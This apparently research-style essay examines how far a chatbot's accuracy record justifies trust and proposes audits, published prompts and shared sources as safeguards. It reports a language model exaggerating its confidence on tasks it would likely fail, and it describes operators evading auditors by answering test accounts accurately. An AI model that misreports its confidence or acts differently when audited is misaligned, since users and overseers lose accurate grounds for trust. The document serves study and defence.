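A record of accuracy is strong evidence that a chatbot doesn't lie often, but only weak evidence that it doesn't lie occasionally. If a chatbot would lie only when the stakes are high, its accuracy on low-stakes claims is no evidence of honesty, even if a million more are checked. Checking high-stakes claims would help, since a single one could expose a chatbot that always lies about them. But these checks could still miss a chatbot that lies only when the stakes are even higher.

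Real sources also make honest mistakes. If the honest source accidentally made false claims 1% of the time, 128 true claims wouldn't help the reader distinguish it from the 1% liar. An auditor would have to check whether the errors consistently served somebody's interests.

The fact-check covered some higher-stakes topics, such as COVID-19 and the 2020 election. But the researchers were trying to correct false beliefs and had no obvious reason to lie, so their results can't show what someone with a different aim would do with the same model.

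### New instructions and old reputations

Sobel's adviser is a person with lasting motives, but a chatbot can start misleading people without any earlier plan to do so. Its operator can change its instructions overnight, just as researchers switched GPT-4o from debunking to promoting. A new owner or a hacker could do the same and benefit from the reputation the chatbot earned under its old instructions.

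A model might also distort its answers in response to incentives. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports high or low confidence before each task. The user then either pays it a fee to do the task or does the work herself. A strategic agent tries to collect as many fees as possible, and it gets paid even if it fails. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and if she does the work herself, she never learns whether it would have succeeded.

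The researchers proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side could gain by changing strategy). If the user assumed that all reports were honest, she would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without appearing dishonest.

When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy. The researchers calculated that this behaviour would eliminate 68% of the user's potential gain from delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the exaggeration removed from the reports, so even a user who knew how the agent exaggerated couldn't recover that part.

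The user's loss fell from 562% to 36% of the possible gains as the share of able agents rose from none to all. This supports the view that competence makes a system safer, although even able agents caused a loss when they reported strategically.

The game may overestimate how much people learn from experience. Its user delegates a task and then sees whether it succeeded. Someone who believes a false claim in a debunking dialogue may never find out that it was false, so people who say a chatbot has never misled them can only mean that they have never noticed it happening.

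Admissions of doubt don't solve the problem either. In the game, if every strategic agent claims high confidence, an agent that reports low confidence looks honest, so the user will hire it next time. A chatbot that concedes a small point to a believer could gain credibility in the same way, whether or not anyone designed it to.

### How one conversation changes trust

The available experiments offer little evidence that people's trust in a chatbot depends on how well it performs. In a small 2024 sample, Costello and colleagues estimated that trust rose by 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.09) after a debunking dialogue, but there was no control group, and a pleasant chat about cats and dogs might have had a similar effect. The sample was also unusual, since only 211 of the 901 people who entered the survey passed the attention checks and began the conversation.

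In the 2026 study, Costello and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT". In the first experiment, agreement rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after debunking and by 0.52 after promoting, even though the AI's claims were much less accurate when it was promoting.

The difference of 0.15 points is small, and the researchers did not preregister the comparison. In the second experiment, the difference was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078). The direction is somewhat uncertain because the pooled analysis reports higher trust after debunking, in a sentence that also conflicts with the separate results on participants' ratings. A safer conclusion is that trust rose after both kinds of conversation in the first experiment, although many of the claims were false.

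One would expect this if people judge a chatbot by how helpful it seems. A published audit could give them better grounds for trust if they knew about it and understood what it covered.

### How trust changes persuasion

In the three experiments that Costello and colleagues pooled, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and their beliefs moved about 2.1 points further for each additional point of trust. Trust rose by 0.37 to 0.80 points after a single debunking dialogue. If the relationship is causal, that rise would make the next dialogue move beliefs about 0.8 to 1.7 points further.

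A long record of accuracy could have a larger effect, but the trust scale stops at seven. Participants in the 2024 experiments started at about 4.1 on average. If the relationship between trust and persuasion stayed the same at the top of the scale, the debunking effect would be about 6.2 points larger for someone who moved from 4.1 to complete trust. That is nearly half of the ordinary effect in the newest of the three experiments, which was about 13 points.

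Distrust gave people only limited protection against persuasion. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, debunking dialogues still lowered belief by 10.7 points more than unrelated conversations did.

The 2026 study estimated how much each person's belief would rise after promotion and fall after debunking, and added the two together. The sum was 5.4 points higher for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. If that increase were split equally between promotion and debunking, it would be about 2.7 points for each.

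People who used AI more often were persuaded less, by 4.2 points on the same measure for each standard deviation of use. They may have learned from experience how chatbots go wrong, although frequent users also differ from other people in many ways. The result is still a reason not to assume that familiarity makes people credulous. All of these figures are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned people to trust AI more or use it more often.

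A chatbot can also mislead people without a good record. Most of the promoting chatbots in the 2026 study raised belief, even though the consent form warned participants that the information might not be accurate. A record of accuracy could make such a chatbot somewhat more persuasive, but the larger effect might be to attract more users and make them less likely to check its claims.

### What a test of betrayal would need

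None of these experiments tests what happens when a chatbot with a long record of accuracy starts to mislead people. Each participant had one persuasive conversation, so those in the promoting condition had no history of accurate answers from the same chatbot. The trust question was about AI in general, but someone might trust one familiar assistant completely and be wary of all the others.

The corrections in the 2026 study resembled a brief betrayal, in that participants learned that one AI might have misled them. They evidently still listened to a second AI. However, the paper describes a third rating of belief at that point but no new rating of trust. The researchers also presented the second conversation as a correction, which may have made it seem more trustworthy than a conversation with an ordinary chatbot.

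Arghal and colleagues come closer to the theory by studying reputation over repeated rounds. But they tested a language model as the adviser and only calculated how a rational user would respond, so their results show something about how an AI adviser might behave but very little about how real people react to a long run of good advice.

To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to have zero, five or 20 accurate conversations with the same chatbot over several weeks. The chatbot would then argue for a harmless falsehood, such as an invented explanation for a bridge collapse. Researchers could measure how much people's beliefs changed, how many people looked up the evidence, and how much people still trusted the chatbot after learning of the deception. Showing half of each group a certificate that the chatbot had passed an audit would separate the effect of a published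 record from that of personal experience.

The sample size a study needs depends on the size of the effect. In *Just the Facts*, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 190 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference between them, and about 1,700 in each to detect a two-point difference. A fairly small study should therefore be enough to detect a dangerously large effect, but ruling out a small effect would take a much larger one.

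### Repeated, unannounced audits

The most direct safeguard is to keep auditing the chatbot without telling the operator when. The timing of audits matters more than their size, because if an operator used misleading instructions on three days a month, even a large audit on one random day would have only a 10% chance of catching them.

A small daily audit would do much better. Suppose that a checker normally rates 4.5% of a chatbot's claims false, but 22.8% under misleading instructions, as with standard GPT-4o. Every day, an auditor takes one claim from each of 50 random conversations and raises an alarm if the checker rates seven or more false. The alarm would go off on about 96% of days with misleading instructions and about 0.7% of ordinary days, which is about one false alarm every five months.

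Auditors need access to real conversations, because an operator who recognized their test accounts could give those accounts accurate answers and mislead everyone else. Targeted deception is also harder to find than widespread deception. If a chatbot were instructed to mislead in only one conversation in 1,000, a daily sample of 50 would include such a conversation on about 5% of days.

The same alarm would nearly always miss deception that relies on true statements. When GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories under the truth constraint, the checker rated only 5.9% of its claims false. At that rate, the alarm would go off on about 3% of days. Auditors would therefore have to read some conversations as whole arguments, which is slower, and record which conclusion the chatbot argued for. They could then easily spot a debunking chatbot that suddenly began to support conspiracy theories, even if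 every claim it made were true.

### Publishing the instructions

Operators could also publish their chatbot's instructions. Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that operators could disclose the prompt and any further training and label sources clearly, although they proposed this to encourage believers to use such chatbots.

An honest operator may be able to disclose that a chatbot is trying to persuade people without making it much less effective. When Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, the debunking effect was not clearly weaker, although their experiment could have missed a small reduction.

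The same result is less encouraging for consumer protection, because knowing the chatbot's aim didn't clearly make people harder to persuade. They may have been right to listen, since they were talking to a debunking AI. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that disclosing a chatbot's purpose will protect people if the chatbot is misleading.

Publishing a chatbot's prompt is probably more useful to auditors and journalists, who could notice a change and test its effects. They would need a way to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, and they would need to know about changes to the model, since the prompt only partly determines the answers. For example, the version of GPT-4o without safeguards was less accurate at debunking than the standard version under the same kind of prompt.

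### Links as a shared safeguard

Few people open the links a chatbot gives, but those who check them carefully can protect many others. If a chatbot gives the same false claim to 200 people and each has a 2% chance of checking it, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will. This works only if the reader can report the error and the operator, or an outside auditor, acts on the report.

This kind of protection is harder to achieve in debunking dialogues because the chatbot tailors its evidence to each person. An invented document may appear in only one conversation, and the chance that anyone will check it is then only 2%. Operators could reduce the problem by having the chatbot use a shared library of sources. Readers, auditors and hostile critics would then all examine the same documents, and a correction would help everyone who received the evidence.

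The links also have to lead to the relevant passage. Earlier experiments showed that a link can raise trust even if it is broken or irrelevant, so people could trust a chatbot more than they should if nobody checks its links.

### Limiting trust to the audited use

The last safeguard is to trust the chatbot only for the kind of task that the auditors tested. The 2024 fact-check covered GPT-4 Turbo arguing against popular conspiracy theories under the researchers' prompt, so it gives hardly any reason to trust the same model on a medical decision.

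Ordinary users can't be expected to remember the model, purpose, topics and date of the last audit, so the operator or auditor could put them on a short label next to the chat window. The label should expire when the operator changes the model or its instructions, even if the operator considers the change an improvement.

Narrow trust also greatly reduces what a dishonest operator could gain from a single lie. For example, people might use a debunking chatbot to learn about the moon landings but consult other sources before voting or refusing a vaccine. They could rely on it for more important questions as its record on such questions grew, but a dishonest operator could still wait for that trust before lying. For decisions that are hard to reverse, checking an independent source is therefore worthwhile even if the chatbot has never been caught in an error.
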